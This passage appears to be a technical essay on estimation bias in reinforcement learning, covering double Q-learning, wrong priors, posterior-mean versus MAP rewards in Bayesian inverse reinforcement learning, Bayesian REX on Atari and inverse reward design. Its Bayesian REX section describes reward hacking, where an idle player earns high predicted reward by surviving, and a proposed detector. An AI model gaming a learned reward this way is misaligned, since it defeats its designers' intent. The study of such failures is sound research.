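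The values are so close together that little random variation remains between the bets, and the remaining error is one they all share. A lucky early win raises the maximum, which is part of the target for every bet. Each later target contains 95% of the shared error, so with a learning rate of 1/n the error shrinks only in proportion to n to the power −0.05. Halving it takes about a million times as many trials. A learning rate that falls more slowly, 1/n to the power 0.8, brought the values down to between $9.58 and $9.64, but with these values the player would still keep betting.

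Random rewards are not essential. Van Hasselt points out that random transitions cause the same overestimation even when each reward is fixed.

### Double Q-learning

Double Q-learning avoids the overestimation by using one set of data to choose an action and another to value it. It keeps two tables, A and B, and repeats these steps:

1. Take an action, usually one with a high average value across the two tables, and observe the reward and the next state.
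2. Choose at random which table to update, say A.
3. In table A, find the action with the highest value in the next state.
4. Look up the value of that action in table B.
5. Move A's entry for the original state and action towards the reward plus γ times the value from B.

When the choice in step 2 is B, the tables swap roles. The two tables learn from different experiences, so a lucky run that makes an action look best in A does not also raise its value in B. Van Hasselt proves that both tables converge to the optimal values in a finite problem if the algorithm tries every action in every state infinitely often and the learning rates fall at a suitable pace. In the roulette game, double Q-learning converged much faster than Q-learning and did not noticeably underestimate the values.

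In general, though, it can underestimate them, because the value from the second table is right on average for the chosen action, but that action may not be the best. In the example of ten routes with a normal prior, suppose an operator tries each route twice, chooses by the first reading and uses the second as the forecast. The forecast will average 1.09, which matches the average value of the chosen route, but the best of the ten routes is worth 1.54 on average.

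Separating the data also wastes some of it if the operator chooses using only half the readings. Using the average of both readings, the operator would choose a route worth 1.26. Double Q-learning avoids part of this loss because it uses both tables to choose actions.

Van Hasselt's second experiment measures values and decisions separately, and shows that a value estimate can be poor even when the ranking of the actions is good. An agent crosses a small grid, receiving −12 or +10 at random for each step and +5 for finishing. The best policy finishes in five actions and earns an average of 0.2 per action. Double Q-learning found clearly better policies than Q-learning, but after 10,000 steps its estimate of the starting state's value was hardly any closer than Q-learning's to the correct 0.36.

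The underestimate can be larger than the overestimate it replaces. In Smith and Winkler's example with options worth −1, 0 and 1, the highest estimate exceeds the best value by 0.22 on average. Valuing the chosen option with a second, equally precise set of estimates would give a result 0.32 below the best value on average, because the chosen option is worth only 0.68 on average. If the three options are equally good, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 on average and the second set has no bias. Van Hasselt's 2013 paper proves that either method can have the larger bias. It also cites proofs that, for normal variables and many others, no estimator of the highest true value is unbiased in every case. The slope of the highest true value changes abruptly where one option overtakes another, and an estimator's average over noisy data changes too smoothly to match it.

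The same paper reinterprets a result from Varma and Simon (2006), who tested a classifier with a true error rate of 50%. When they picked the settings that scored best and reported that score, the error rate appeared to be 41.7%. When they used separate data for choosing the settings and for scoring them, it appeared to be 54.2%. Varma and Simon attributed the excess over 50% to the smaller training sets, while van Hasselt attributes it to the bias from sometimes choosing worse settings. His explanation works only if some settings really were better than others, because his theorem implies no such bias if all of them had a true error rate of 50%.

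Double Q-learning did not end the problem. *Double Q-learning for Value-based* (2025) still describes overestimation as pervasive in many reinforcement learning algorithms.

### When the prior is wrong

Posterior means remove the disappointment only if the prior is right. Ben-Haim objects to Smith and Winkler's remedy by asking where the probability distributions are supposed to come from. The table shows the effect of assuming the wrong width for the prior. The true rewards still have a standard deviation of 1, so the best-looking of the ten routes has an average true reward of 1.09 in every row.

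| Assumed standard deviation | Forecast for the best of ten | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| 1 (correct) | 1.09 | 0.60 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 1.96 | 2.08 | 1.95 |
| Unlimited (flat prior) | 2.18 | 3.00 | 2.00 |

A prior that is too wide corrects only part of the optimizer's curse. At a standard deviation of 3, the operator expects 0.87 too much from the winner and also picks route A over route B. The choice switches from B to A at 2.69, so a moderate error in the width doesn't affect this decision. A prior that is too narrow makes the operator too pessimistic. At a standard deviation of 0.5, the operator ranks route B below a familiar route known to be worth 1.2, although B is worth 1.6 on average.

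Shrinking towards the wrong prior mean can be worse than not correcting at all. Suppose the planner shrinks towards 0 when the routes actually average m. The forecast for the winning route is then too low by m/2, while the raw reading is too high by 1.09, so the raw reading is closer to the truth once m exceeds 2.18.

Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, found the same pattern in simulated experiments at an online platform. The platform launches a change only if its estimated effect passes a significance test. With the correct prior, the posterior means of the launched changes had no bias on average, however noisy the experiments were. As the true average effect moved away from the assumed prior mean of 0, the posterior means got worse and the raw estimates got better.

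They also tried true effects with heavier tails than the normal prior assumes, so that a few changes had very large effects. With very heavy tails, shrinking with the normal prior did worse than not shrinking at all. A normal prior with variance 1 shrinks a reading of 10 to 5. Under a Cauchy prior, which has much heavier tails, the posterior mean would be about 9.8, because a real effect of that size is far more plausible than an error of ten standard deviations.

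Chen (2023), in *Mean-variance constrained priors have finite maximum Bayes risk*, shows that if the assumed prior has the correct mean and variance and the noise is normal, the expected squared error of the posterior mean stays bounded, whatever the shapes of the assumed and true priors. This is reassuring for someone who can estimate the mean and variance but not the tails. However, the bound does not cover true effects with infinite variance, and it applies to a typical option, not specifically to the one chosen.

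In the simulations, posterior means also fail when the prior for each effect is correct but the selection used data that the estimate leaves out. The platform may launch a change because both clicks and revenue rose, then estimate the effect on revenue from the revenue data alone. If the two effects are correlated, the rise in clicks is evidence about revenue, and ignoring it makes the revenue estimate too low. The argument for posterior means requires the planner to account for everything that influenced the choice.

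Mudd and colleagues discuss Dawid's (1994) argument that a Bayesian needs no correction for selection because the posterior already includes the observed data. They agree when the platform tests many different changes and the prior describes how their effects vary, but not when someone tests a single change repeatedly and keeps only the successful tests, because the posterior then leaves out the evidence from the failures.

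One answer to Ben-Haim is to estimate the prior from the options themselves. The variance of the readings from the ten routes should equal the prior variance plus the noise variance, so subtracting the noise variance of 1 from the observed variance estimates the prior variance. With ten routes, this estimate has a standard error of 0.94, almost as large as the true value of 1. With a thousand routes, the standard error falls to 0.09. A company with a long record of experiments can therefore estimate its prior much better than an operator with a handful of routes.

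Mudd and colleagues estimate a general prior variance from past experiments and adjust it for each new one. A large estimate gets a wider prior and so less shrinkage. When the general prior variance and the noise variance are both 1, their formula shrinks an estimate of 2 to 1.11, but an estimate of 10 only to 9.62. The method uses each estimate twice, once to set the width of the prior and once to update it. This makes it somewhat less accurate when the normal prior is correct but offers protection when it is not.

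They tested the method on 167 experiments at Meta, their employer, which had repeated each one on new users or advertisers. Compared with the raw estimates, ordinary shrinkage reduced the average error in predicting the repeat results by 12%, and the adjusted version reduced it by 21%. The repeats are noisy too, but they give some evidence that an estimated prior can help when the true one is unknown.

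Ben-Haim considers robust satisficing, a method that needs no prior. The planner sets a minimum acceptable reward and picks the option whose estimate could be too high by the most, relative to its typical error, without the true reward falling below that minimum. For a minimum of 1, route A's estimate could be too high by (3 − 1)/2 = 1 standard deviation and route B's by (2 − 1)/0.5 = 2, so the planner picks B. For any minimum above 1.67, the planner picks A. The choice of minimum can therefore change the decision, just as the choice of prior can.

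## A five-state chain: the argument for the most probable reward

Ben-Haim objects to posterior means because nobody knows the right prior, but Choi and Kim object to them even when the prior is good. They argue that in inverse reinforcement learning, the posterior mean averages over every possible reward, including infinitely many that conflict with the expert's behaviour. These rewards can pull the mean so far that the optimal policy for the mean also conflicts with that behaviour. They consider the MAP estimate, the single most probable reward, more robust. Their argument seems to contradict Ramachandran and Amir's theorem that planning with the mean gives the lowest expected policy loss, but Choi and Kim's main example is small enough to check.

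### The example

An agent moves along a chain of five states, numbered from left to right, and has two actions. Advancing takes it one state to the right with probability 0.6 and one state to the left with probability 0.4. Resetting takes it to state 1. The reward per step is 0.1 in state 1, 1 in state 5, and 0 in the other three. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy is to advance in every state.

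The learner knows that the middle states have zero reward and has to infer the other two rewards, both between 0 and 1. Its data contain the optimal action for every state. Choi and Kim use the Boltzmann likelihood, in which a higher α means the expert errs less. Their priors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, centred on the true rewards of 0.1 and 1.

Even with these favourable priors, the best policy for the posterior mean resets in state 1, while the best policy for the MAP estimate advances in every state, as the expert does. When Choi and Kim use uniform priors instead, the policy for the mean resets in states 1 and 2, and the MAP policy still matches the expert's.

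The mistake is costly, because an agent that resets in state 1 never leaves it. It collects 0.1 per step forever, for a discounted total of 1, whereas advancing from state 1 is worth 2.14. (These figures and those below assume that an agent trying to move past either end of the chain stays where it is.)

### How much of the answer the prior supplies

Limiting the rewards to between 0 and 1 cuts off both normal curves. Their peaks stay at 0.1 and 1, but their means move to 0.47 and 0.54. So before seeing any data, a MAP planner has the true rewards, while a planner that uses the means expects almost the same reward at both ends of the chain.

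Advancing is the best action in state 1 only if the reward in state 5 is at least 3.88 times the reward in state 1. The ratio of the prior means is 1.15, so the demonstrations have to raise it substantially. The policies that Choi and Kim report imply that the ratio reached between 3.09 and 3.88 with the normal priors, and between 2.49 and 3.09 with the uniform priors.

The MAP estimate also gave the right policy under a uniform prior, which has no peak, so the prior does not fully explain the result. With a uniform prior, the MAP estimate is the reward that makes the data most probable. Lowering the reward of state 1 or raising that of state 5 makes advancing look better in every state, so the MAP estimate is 0 for state 1 and 1 for state 5, whatever the value of α. These are the most extreme values allowed, and in this chain they happen to be close to the true rewards.

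A bad prior can distort the MAP estimate as easily as the mean. Suppose both priors were centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and α were 1. After one demonstrated action per state, the MAP estimate would be about 0.48 for state 1 and 0.51 for state 5, and the best policy under that estimate would reset in every state.

### Matching the expert or maximising expected value

With α = 1, uniform priors and one demonstrated action per state, numerical integration gives a posterior mean reward of about 0.25 for state 1 and 0.64 for state 5. Their ratio of 2.6 leads to the policy that Choi and Kim report for uniform priors. The table shows the value of each action in state 1 under the true rewards, this posterior mean, and an illustrative mean of 0.45 for state 1 and 0.55 for state 5, which a learner with weaker evidence might have.

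| Policy, starting in state 1 | True rewards (0.1, 1) | Posterior mean (0.25, 0.64) | Weaker evidence (0.45, 0.55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance in every state | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Reset in state 1 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 4.5 |

A policy's value is linear in the reward, so the last two columns also give each policy's average value over the corresponding posterior. Resetting has the higher average in both, so the theorem holds. Choi and Kim's example shows that the policy with the highest posterior expected value can differ from the expert's policy and can do worse under the true reward. Any method that acts under uncertainty will sometimes do worse than one whose guess happened to be right.

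Choi and Kim count disagreement with the expert as a fault in itself, which it is if the aim is to imitate. In *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023) criticise point estimates because many rewards can explain the same behaviour, but accept that a single estimate can be useful for reproducing what an expert does. If the aim is instead to do well under the expert's reward, copying the expert is only a means to that. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) point out that a learner who knows enough about the reward can outperform a Boltzmann expert, because that expert sometimes chooses a worse action.

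The weight the expert's action deserves depends on α. With α = 1, an expert who knew the true rewards would advance in state 1 only 53% of the time, so seeing that action once is weak evidence. Such an expert would choose the best action in all five states only 19% of the time. But Choi and Kim stipulate that the actions in the data are optimal. A planner who knew this would have much stronger evidence than the Boltzmann likelihood with α = 1 provides.

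### Where the conflict comes from

Choi and Kim call the set of rewards that make a given policy optimal the policy's reward optimality region. Linear inequalities bound this region, and each compares following the policy with taking one other action once and then returning to the policy.

The region is therefore convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. If a policy is optimal under two rewards, then under both it is worth at least as much as any other policy from every state. Averaging the two rewards averages each policy's values with the same weights, so the policy remains optimal. The same reasoning applies to a whole distribution of rewards. If the posterior gives no probability to rewards outside the region, its mean lies inside the region, and the expert's policy is optimal for the mean.

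So the posterior mean can lead to a different policy only if the posterior gives some probability to rewards outside that set. With a Boltzmann likelihood, it always does if the prior does, because every action has a positive probability under every reward.

In the chain, advancing everywhere is optimal in a region that covers 13% of the square of possible rewards. With α = 1, the five demonstrated actions raise that region's posterior probability to about 49%. The rest of the square includes rewards for which resetting is far better. If both ends gave a reward of 0.9, resetting from state 1 would be worth 9 and advancing only 4.1. Resetting would then be better by 4.9, whereas advancing is better by only 1.1 under the true rewards. As with the mountain road, the average takes into account the size of an error as well as its probability.

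As α grows, the posterior concentrates in the region. In the limit, with uniform priors, its mean is 0.09 for state 1 and 0.67 for state 5. The ratio is 7.8, and the optimal policy for the mean reward advances in every state. Choi and Kim's finding therefore comes from combining averaging with a likelihood that treats optimal demonstrations as noisy, not from averaging alone.

Setting α very high is the right response only if the expert doesn't err. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, varied the noise of simulated experts and the noise the learner assumed. With little data, the learner did best when it assumed the expert was noisier than the expert really was. With more data, an accurate assumption worked better, and slightly underestimating the expert's rationality was safer than overestimating it. A planner who raised α to force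 agreement with every demonstration would lose the safety of a low estimate.

More data can also remove the conflict with α unchanged. Mandyam and colleagues estimate the likelihood from recordings of agents with known rewards. They prove that the posterior concentrates on rewards that make the expert's behaviour equally likely as the recordings and the expert's demonstrations accumulate. With a Boltzmann likelihood and a known α, rewards that give the same action probabilities in every state differ only by potential shaping, so their average also differs from each of them only by potential shaping. The posterior mean therefore leads to the same optimal policy as the true reward once the demonstrations cover every state often enough.

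### Gridworlds and a racetrack

Choi and Kim also compare the two estimates on larger problems. They use BIRL, Ramachandran and Amir's method, to approximate the posterior mean with a random walk. Their own method, MAP-B, uses the same prior and likelihood but climbs the gradient of the posterior to find a peak.

In the first set of experiments, an agent moves around a square grid. Each move fails with probability 0.3 and sends the agent in a random direction. The grid consists of regions, each with its own reward weight, which Choi and Kim draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 0.1. The learner sees ten expert runs of 50 steps each. The table gives averages over ten such data sets. Value loss is another name for policy loss, and weight error is the distance between the true and estimated weights.

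| Prior | Grid | Weights | Value loss, BIRL | Value loss, MAP-B | Weight error, BIRL | Weight error, MAP-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (correct) | 24 × 24 | 36 | 2.21 | 0.16 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Normal (correct) | 24 × 24 | 144 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 1.36 | 1.30 |
| Normal (correct) | 32 × 32 | 64 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Normal (correct) | 32 × 32 | 256 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 1.71 | 1.62 |
| Uniform | 24 × 24 | 36 | 1.38 | 0.13 | 3.27 | 4.45 |
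| Uniform | 24 × 24 | 144 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 5.67 | 8.46 |
| Uniform | 32 × 32 | 64 | 0.35 | 1.63 | 3.78 | 5.68 |
| Uniform | 32 × 32 | 256 | 2.24 | 1.34 | 7.89 | 10.50 |

Choi and Kim write that MAP-B was consistently better on both measures, but BIRL did better in 5 of the 16 comparisons. With a uniform prior, BIRL had the smaller weight error in all four cases and the smaller value loss in one of them.

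For planning, the value losses matter more, and MAP-B has the smaller loss in seven of those eight comparisons. If the methods were equally good and the comparisons independent, a split at least this uneven would occur 7% of the time. The table has no error bars, so it is hard to tell which gaps are real. In three of the four cases with the correct prior, the gap is 0.13 or less. The exception is the first row, where BIRL's loss is 2.21 although its weight error is almost the same as MAP-B's. One or two very bad runs out of ten could account for that. Losses of the necessary size do occur on this grid, since maximum margin planning, another method in the same comparison, has an average loss of 10.74.

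The weight errors suggest that something besides the choice of estimate made BIRL less accurate. If the prior and likelihood are both correct, no estimate has a lower expected squared error than the exact posterior mean. Yet with the correct prior, BIRL has the larger error in all four cases. (Choi and Kim report the distance and not its square, but this probably doesn't change the order.) The larger error could be due to chance, to a likelihood that allows for mistakes the expert never makes, or to sampling error in the random walk, which may not have run long enough to give an accurate mean. In Choi and Kim's timing results, BIRL converges much more slowly than MAP-B because it needs many more steps and must solve a decision problem with a newly sampled reward at each one. They give no BIRL results for the largest problems, which have 576 and 1,024 weights. The table therefore compares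 two algorithms and doesn't show how an exact posterior mean would have done.

The results with the uniform prior also show that weight error is a poor measure of plan quality. On the smallest problem, MAP-B misses the true weights by 4.45, whereas guessing zero for every weight would miss them by only about 1.9. But MAP-B's policy has a value loss of 0.13, the smallest in the table.

Sampling error is a less likely explanation in the second experiment, a car race with 3,150 states but only five weights. The first expert prefers high speed, with a weight of 1 for reaching the goal and 0.1 for driving fast on the track. Both methods overestimate the weight on speed about threefold, at 0.32 for BIRL and 0.29 for MAP-B. The small difference between these estimates affects the plan. The expert reaches the goal in 20 steps on average, the MAP-B policy in 25 and the BIRL policy in 33, and Choi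 and Kim report that the difference between the two learned policies is statistically significant. With a second expert, who prefers low speed, both methods recover the right policy.

The racetrack is better evidence for the MAP estimate than the gridworlds, but it involves only two experts, both with weights close to the centre of the prior. The prior for the goal weight is centred on its true value of 1, and MAP-B returns exactly 1.00. The posterior mean should give the best average result over rewards drawn from the prior, including those far from its centre. To test this on the racetrack, Choi and Kim would have had to draw many experts from the prior.

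### What newer methods plan with

Choi and Kim prove that five earlier inverse reinforcement learning algorithms, none of them presented as Bayesian, are equivalent to MAP estimation with particular priors and likelihoods. For example, maximum margin planning corresponds to a normal prior, and maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning to a uniform one. A review, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), credits Ramachandran and Amir with a similar result for Ng and Russell's maximum margin algorithm, which corresponds to a Laplacian prior. That prior has a sharp peak at zero, so anyone using the algorithm implicitly assumes that most rewards are zero. These equivalences help people who already use the algorithms see what they are assuming, but they don't show that the MAP estimate is the right summary of the posterior to plan with.

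Point estimates also remain common in practice. Bajgar and colleagues (2026) note that the methods people have scaled up to real-world problems, such as navigation in Google Maps and driving in heavy traffic, generally learn a single reward.

Some papers on Bayesian methods are vague about which summary of the posterior they use. *Bayesian policy gradient and actor-critic algorithms* (2026) describes the expert's reward as "somehow extracted" from the posterior. Others use the posterior for something besides planning. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025), which infers the objectives of language models, uses the posterior's variance to measure how many different rewards fit the observed behaviour, and separately checks how useful the inferred reward is for producing a policy.

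Bajgar and colleagues (2025) state that a learner who wants the highest expected return should find the optimal policy for the posterior mean reward. They distinguish this aim from learning the reward for its own sake, as when a biologist wants to know what motivates a mouse in a maze. A learner with the second aim may want more demonstrations to identify the reward more precisely, even after the best action is clear.

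For applications where errors are dangerous, the paper proposes a stricter criterion than expected return. A policy is "probably approximately correct" if, with probability at least 1 − δ under the posterior, its return is within ε of the best achievable. While the method is still collecting demonstrations, it uses a provisional policy that picks the action most likely to be optimal in each state. This is closer to the MAP estimate, since it counts how often an action is right and ignores by how much. It would send the van over the mountain road, which is usually the better route. This does less harm in a provisional policy, which is only used to find where another demonstration would be informative.

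The 2026 method, QVIRL, plans with the posterior mean or, more cautiously, maximises the conditional value at risk, which is the average return over the worst 10% of the rewards in the posterior. QVIRL approximates a distribution over optimal Q-values and derives the rewards from it, so it doesn't have to solve a new decision problem for every candidate reward. That removes much of the computational advantage that Choi and Kim claimed for the MAP estimate.

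Bajgar and colleagues test QVIRL on 100 random gridworlds with five short demonstrations each. They also run ValueWalk, a slower sampling method, which they use as a reference for the true posterior. They scale returns so that a random policy scores 0 and the best policy for the true reward scores 100.

| Policy | Return under the true reward | Average return over the posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the true reward | 100.0 | 64.0 |
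| ValueWalk, posterior mean | 75.4 | 112.1 |
| ValueWalk, cautious | 75.8 | 107.7 |
| QVIRL, posterior mean | 70.8 | 106.4 |
| QVIRL, cautious | 66.9 | 89.6 |

The first two rows show the same pattern as the five-state chain. The truly optimal policy does badly on average over the posterior because it enters states that the demonstrations never visited and that might have negative rewards. A learner with the same evidence cannot know that these states are safe.

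The posterior averages are also considerably higher than the true returns of the learned policies. The scaling may contribute to this gap, because it depends on the true reward. The learner's prior may also contribute, because it treats the rewards of all states alike, whereas the experimenters made the highest-reward states terminal, meaning that a run ends there. The comparison includes no MAP policy, so it doesn't show how well planning with the most probable reward would have worked in these gridworlds.

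Planning with the mean requires a good approximation of the posterior. AVRIL, an earlier method by Chan and van der Schaar (2021), trains one network to describe the distribution of rewards and another to estimate the Q-values. *X-KD* (2026) explains that a penalty forces the rewards implied by the Q-values to follow the reward distribution. But the second network gives only a single estimate of each Q-value, which makes the reward distribution too narrow. In the gridworlds, AVRIL's 90% intervals contained the true reward 52% of the time, compared with 90% for QVIRL. The policy planned with AVRIL's posterior mean scored −22.2 under the true reward, worse than acting at random.

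Averaging can also go wrong when the demonstrations come from several people. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (Katupilla and Lakshminath, 2026) simulates a mix of experts, some who seek red objects and avoid blue ones and others who do the reverse. A method that fits one reward to all the demonstrations gets an average that describes neither group. The paper's method infers the number of groups and a separate reward for each. It sorted 20 demonstrations from two groups perfectly, but made many errors with three groups whose behaviour overlapped.

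Katupilla and Lakshminath evaluate the sorting and the estimated weights, but not the resulting policies. The groups matter to a planner if it can identify which group the person it is serving belongs to, because it can then use that group's posterior mean. If it can't and must commit to one plan, the average reward over both groups still gives the correct expected value, even though no one has that reward.

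## Rewards learned from rankings and from a designer's specification

Ramachandran and Amir's method has to solve a decision problem for every candidate reward, because the Boltzmann likelihood depends on each action's value under that reward. This is quick on a small grid, but in a video game it means training a new player each time. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, avoid this by learning from rankings. Their method, Bayesian REX, needs recordings of play of varying quality and a label marking the better recording in each pair.

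### From rankings to a posterior

Bayesian REX uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons. If R(i) is the total reward of recording i under a candidate reward, then

P(j ranked above i) = exp(βR(j)) / (exp(βR(i)) + exp(βR(j))).

This is a Boltzmann likelihood in which the options are two finished recordings, and β has the same role that α had for actions. The likelihood of a set of rankings is the product over all pairs, and twelve recordings give 66 pairs.

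The reward for a moment of play is a weighted sum of 64 features. A neural network computes the features from the screen, and Brown and colleagues train it beforehand on tasks such as predicting the player's next action or which of two clips ranks higher. They then freeze the network, so only the 64 weights remain uncertain. A recording's total reward is the weighted sum of its feature totals, and the method needs to compute those totals only once.

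The method samples the posterior by taking a random walk through the possible weights. At each step it changes the weights slightly and compares the posterior density before and after. It always accepts a move to a higher density, and accepts a move to a lower one with probability equal to the new density divided by the old one. A laptop produced 100,000 samples in about five minutes. For the same games, Ramachandran and Amir's method would need more than ten hours of training for a single sample.

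In small gridworlds, Brown and colleagues could run both Bayesian REX and Ramachandran and Amir's older method, and they planned with the posterior mean in each case. With ten random runs ranked by their true reward, Bayesian REX had an average policy loss of 0.019, almost the same as the older method's 0.020 with ten optimal demonstrations. With two ranked runs, which provide only one comparison, its loss was 1.779, against 0.044 for the older method with two optimal demonstrations. Bayesian REX also did worse when it had only optimal demonstrations and had to generate bad runs to rank below them. With 30 demonstrations, its loss was 0.034, against 0.006 for the older method.

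### Atari scores with the mean and the MAP reward

The main experiment uses five Atari games, with the score hidden from the learner. Brown and colleagues ranked twelve mediocre recordings by their true scores, sampled the posterior, and used PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, to train one player on the mean reward and another on the MAP reward. An earlier version of the work, Brown and Niekum (2019), *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, made the same comparison with differently trained features. The table gives average scores over 30 games.

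| Game | Best recording | 2020, mean | 2020, MAP | 2019, mean | 2019, MAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,505 | 5,870 | 879 | 1,843 |
| Breakout | 32 | 391 | 393 | 393 | 420 |
| Enduro | 84 | 488 | 135 | 450 | 570 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 735 | 606 | 967 | 571 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,119 | 961 | 1,438 | 1,440 |

In 2020 both rewards produced players that beat the best recording in every game. The mean did better in three games and the MAP estimate in two, but only the mean's leads in Enduro and Seaquest are large compared with the variation between games. In 2019 the MAP estimate did better in four games out of five, including Enduro.

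The 2020 paper's labels are also inconsistent. Two tables in its appendix show the same scores with "mean" and "MAP" swapped. Separate evaluations of the trained players give the same order as the main table for four games and the opposite order for Beam Rider, where the gap is small.

Even the clear gaps may have little to do with the choice of estimate. When Brown and colleagues trained the features on rankings alone, the two Enduro scores were 473 and 479 and the two Seaquest scores were 675 and 671, so it hardly matters which label belongs to which score. Each score also seems to come from a single training run, and PPO can learn quite different policies from the same reward. Because each game has only one true reward, the scores neither support nor refute Choi and Kim's argument for the MAP estimate.

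### A policy that does nothing

Brown and colleagues noticed that players that survived longer tended to have higher predicted returns. To see whether a useless player could exploit this, they evaluated one that never acts. The table compares it with the best of four players that they had partly trained on the true score. For Breakout, the table also includes the player trained on the MAP reward. The fifth percentile is the return that a player exceeds under 95% of the sampled rewards.

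| Game and player | Mean predicted return | Fifth percentile | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, partly trained | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Beam Rider, does nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| Breakout, partly trained | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41 |
| Breakout, trained on MAP | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401 |
| Breakout, does nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Seaquest, partly trained | 55.8 | 25.3 | 888 |
| Seaquest, does nothing | 2,471.6 | 842.5 | 0 |

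In Beam Rider, the idle player earns about a nineteenth as much predicted reward per step as the partly trained player. But it survives for 99,994 steps, until the emulator times out, while the partly trained player survives for only 2,965, so the idle player's total predicted reward is higher. A planner that chose between the two by their posterior means would pick the idle player and score nothing.

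The rankings had encouraged this mistake. Better recordings tended to be longer, so giving a small reward for each step survived fit the rankings well. Brown and colleagues also rule out any weights that would give the worst recording a negative total reward. This excludes some possible reward functions, although they describe it as a harmless shift of the rewards, because a weighted sum of features has no separate constant to shift. The restriction probably adds to the tendency to reward survival.

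The fifth percentile is very low because no recording shows what 100,000 steps of inactivity are worth, and small differences between the sampled rewards at each step add up to a huge difference in the total. Brown and colleagues suggest that a poor lower tail could therefore help detect reward hacking, which means scoring well on a learned or written reward without doing what its designer wanted.

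This warning is unreliable in the other two games. In Breakout, the lower tail is worst for the player that scored 401, because that player reached bricks that no recording had reached. The idle player's tail looks much safer. In Seaquest, the idle player has by far the best mean and the best tail.

Adding ranked recordings corrected both cases. In Seaquest, Brown and colleagues added one recording of the idle player, and its mean return fell to −321.7, well below the others. In Breakout, they added one recording of the MAP player, ranked best, and one of the idle player, ranked worst. The mean return was then 606.8 for the MAP player and −5.0 for the idle player. With these additions, a planner using only the posterior mean would have rejected the idle player in both games.

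### Why averaging needs a common scale

Averaging several rewards makes sense only if a point means the same thing in each, and comparisons don't guarantee this. The Bradley-Terry probability depends only on β times the difference between two totals, so adding a constant to both totals changes nothing, and doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β. The data can therefore identify the product of the reward's scale and β, but not either one separately.

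Fixing β at 1 determines the scale of the reward in principle, because the scale then reflects how reliably the ranker picks the better recording. If the ranker never makes a mistake, a larger scale always fits the data better, though the improvement soon becomes tiny. A recording that is 5 points better wins with probability 0.993, and one that is 100 points better wins almost certainly. These two gaps are hard to distinguish from a few comparisons, but a sampled reward with a gap of 100 counts twenty times as much in the mean as one with a gap of 5.

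Suppose that nine of ten sampled rewards favour a careful policy by 1 point, and the tenth favours a fast one by 12. The mean then favours the fast policy by 0.3. If the 12 points reflect how much the outcome matters, following the mean is right, as it was for the mountain road. But if they only reflect how consistent the ranker was, the planner wrongly treats that consistency as strength of preference.

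To put the samples on one scale, Brown and colleagues divide each proposed set of weights by its length, so that the squares of the weights add up to 1. (By their formula, multiplying the rewards by a constant changes the ranking likelihood unless β changes too, although they write that rescaling leaves it unchanged. Adding a constant does leave it unchanged.) Brown and Niekum instead make the absolute values of the weights add up to 1.

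These two rules give different means. A reward that depends on a single feature has a weight of 1 under either rule, but one that depends equally on 64 features has weights of 1/8 under the first and 1/64 under the second, so it influences the mean eight times as much under the first. The units of the features also matter, because halving a feature's values halves the effect of a given weight. Normalisation stops a few samples from dominating the mean just because of their scale, but each rule implies a different assumption about how much is at stake under each reward.

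### Lava in a designer's blind spot

A written reward can also be evidence about a latent reward. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written reward as evidence of what its designer wants, which may differ from what it literally rewards. In the paper's example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her reward works well in the training environment, which contains only dirt, grass and targets. Then the robot encounters lava, which she never considered.

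Their likelihood assumes that Alice is good but not perfect at writing rewards for the environment she had in mind. She writes a reward with probability proportional to exp(βU), where U is the true value of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training. A high β means that she rarely writes a bad reward. To turn this into a probability, the planner has to compare the written reward with all the others she could have written, planning the robot's behaviour again for each one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate this comparison either by using a sample of alternative rewards or by treating the behaviour that the written reward produces as expert demonstrations and applying maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

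No reward Alice writes can make the robot drive over lava in an environment without lava. The true weight on lava therefore has no effect on U, and the written reward provides no evidence about it. If the lava weight is independent of the other weights under the prior, its posterior is the same as its prior. If that prior is also symmetric around zero, the posterior mean is zero.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shortcut crosses two lava cells and saves four steps, each with a reward of −1. A lava cell is worth −10, 0 or +10 with equal probability, so the shortcut changes the total reward by −16, 4 or 24 compared with going round, an average of 4. A planner that uses the posterior mean therefore takes the shortcut. Alice's reward gives lava no weight, so a robot that follows it literally takes the shortcut too. If lava is really worth −10, both get 16 less reward than they would have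 by going round.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that planning with the posterior mean would ignore the uncertainty they have inferred. Their planner instead draws a set of rewards from the posterior and chooses the path with the best worst case. The shortcut's worst case is −16, so the robot takes the longer path.

That result depends on using the route round the lava as the zero point. If the planner instead sets the shortcut to zero under every reward, going round is worth 16, −4 or −24, and the cautious planner takes the shortcut to avoid the worst case of −24. The posterior mean favours the shortcut by 4 with either zero point, because adding a constant to each reward doesn't change the difference between the routes' averages. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points and had the most success with the average features of the robot's behaviour in training.

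They also found it much more reliable to take the worst case separately at each step than once for the whole path. A small sample of reward functions may include one that makes lava very bad and another that makes some other terrain very bad, but none that does both. The drawback of taking the worst case at each step is that the planner guards against a combination of rewards that no single function in the sample assigns.

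### What the cautious planner achieved

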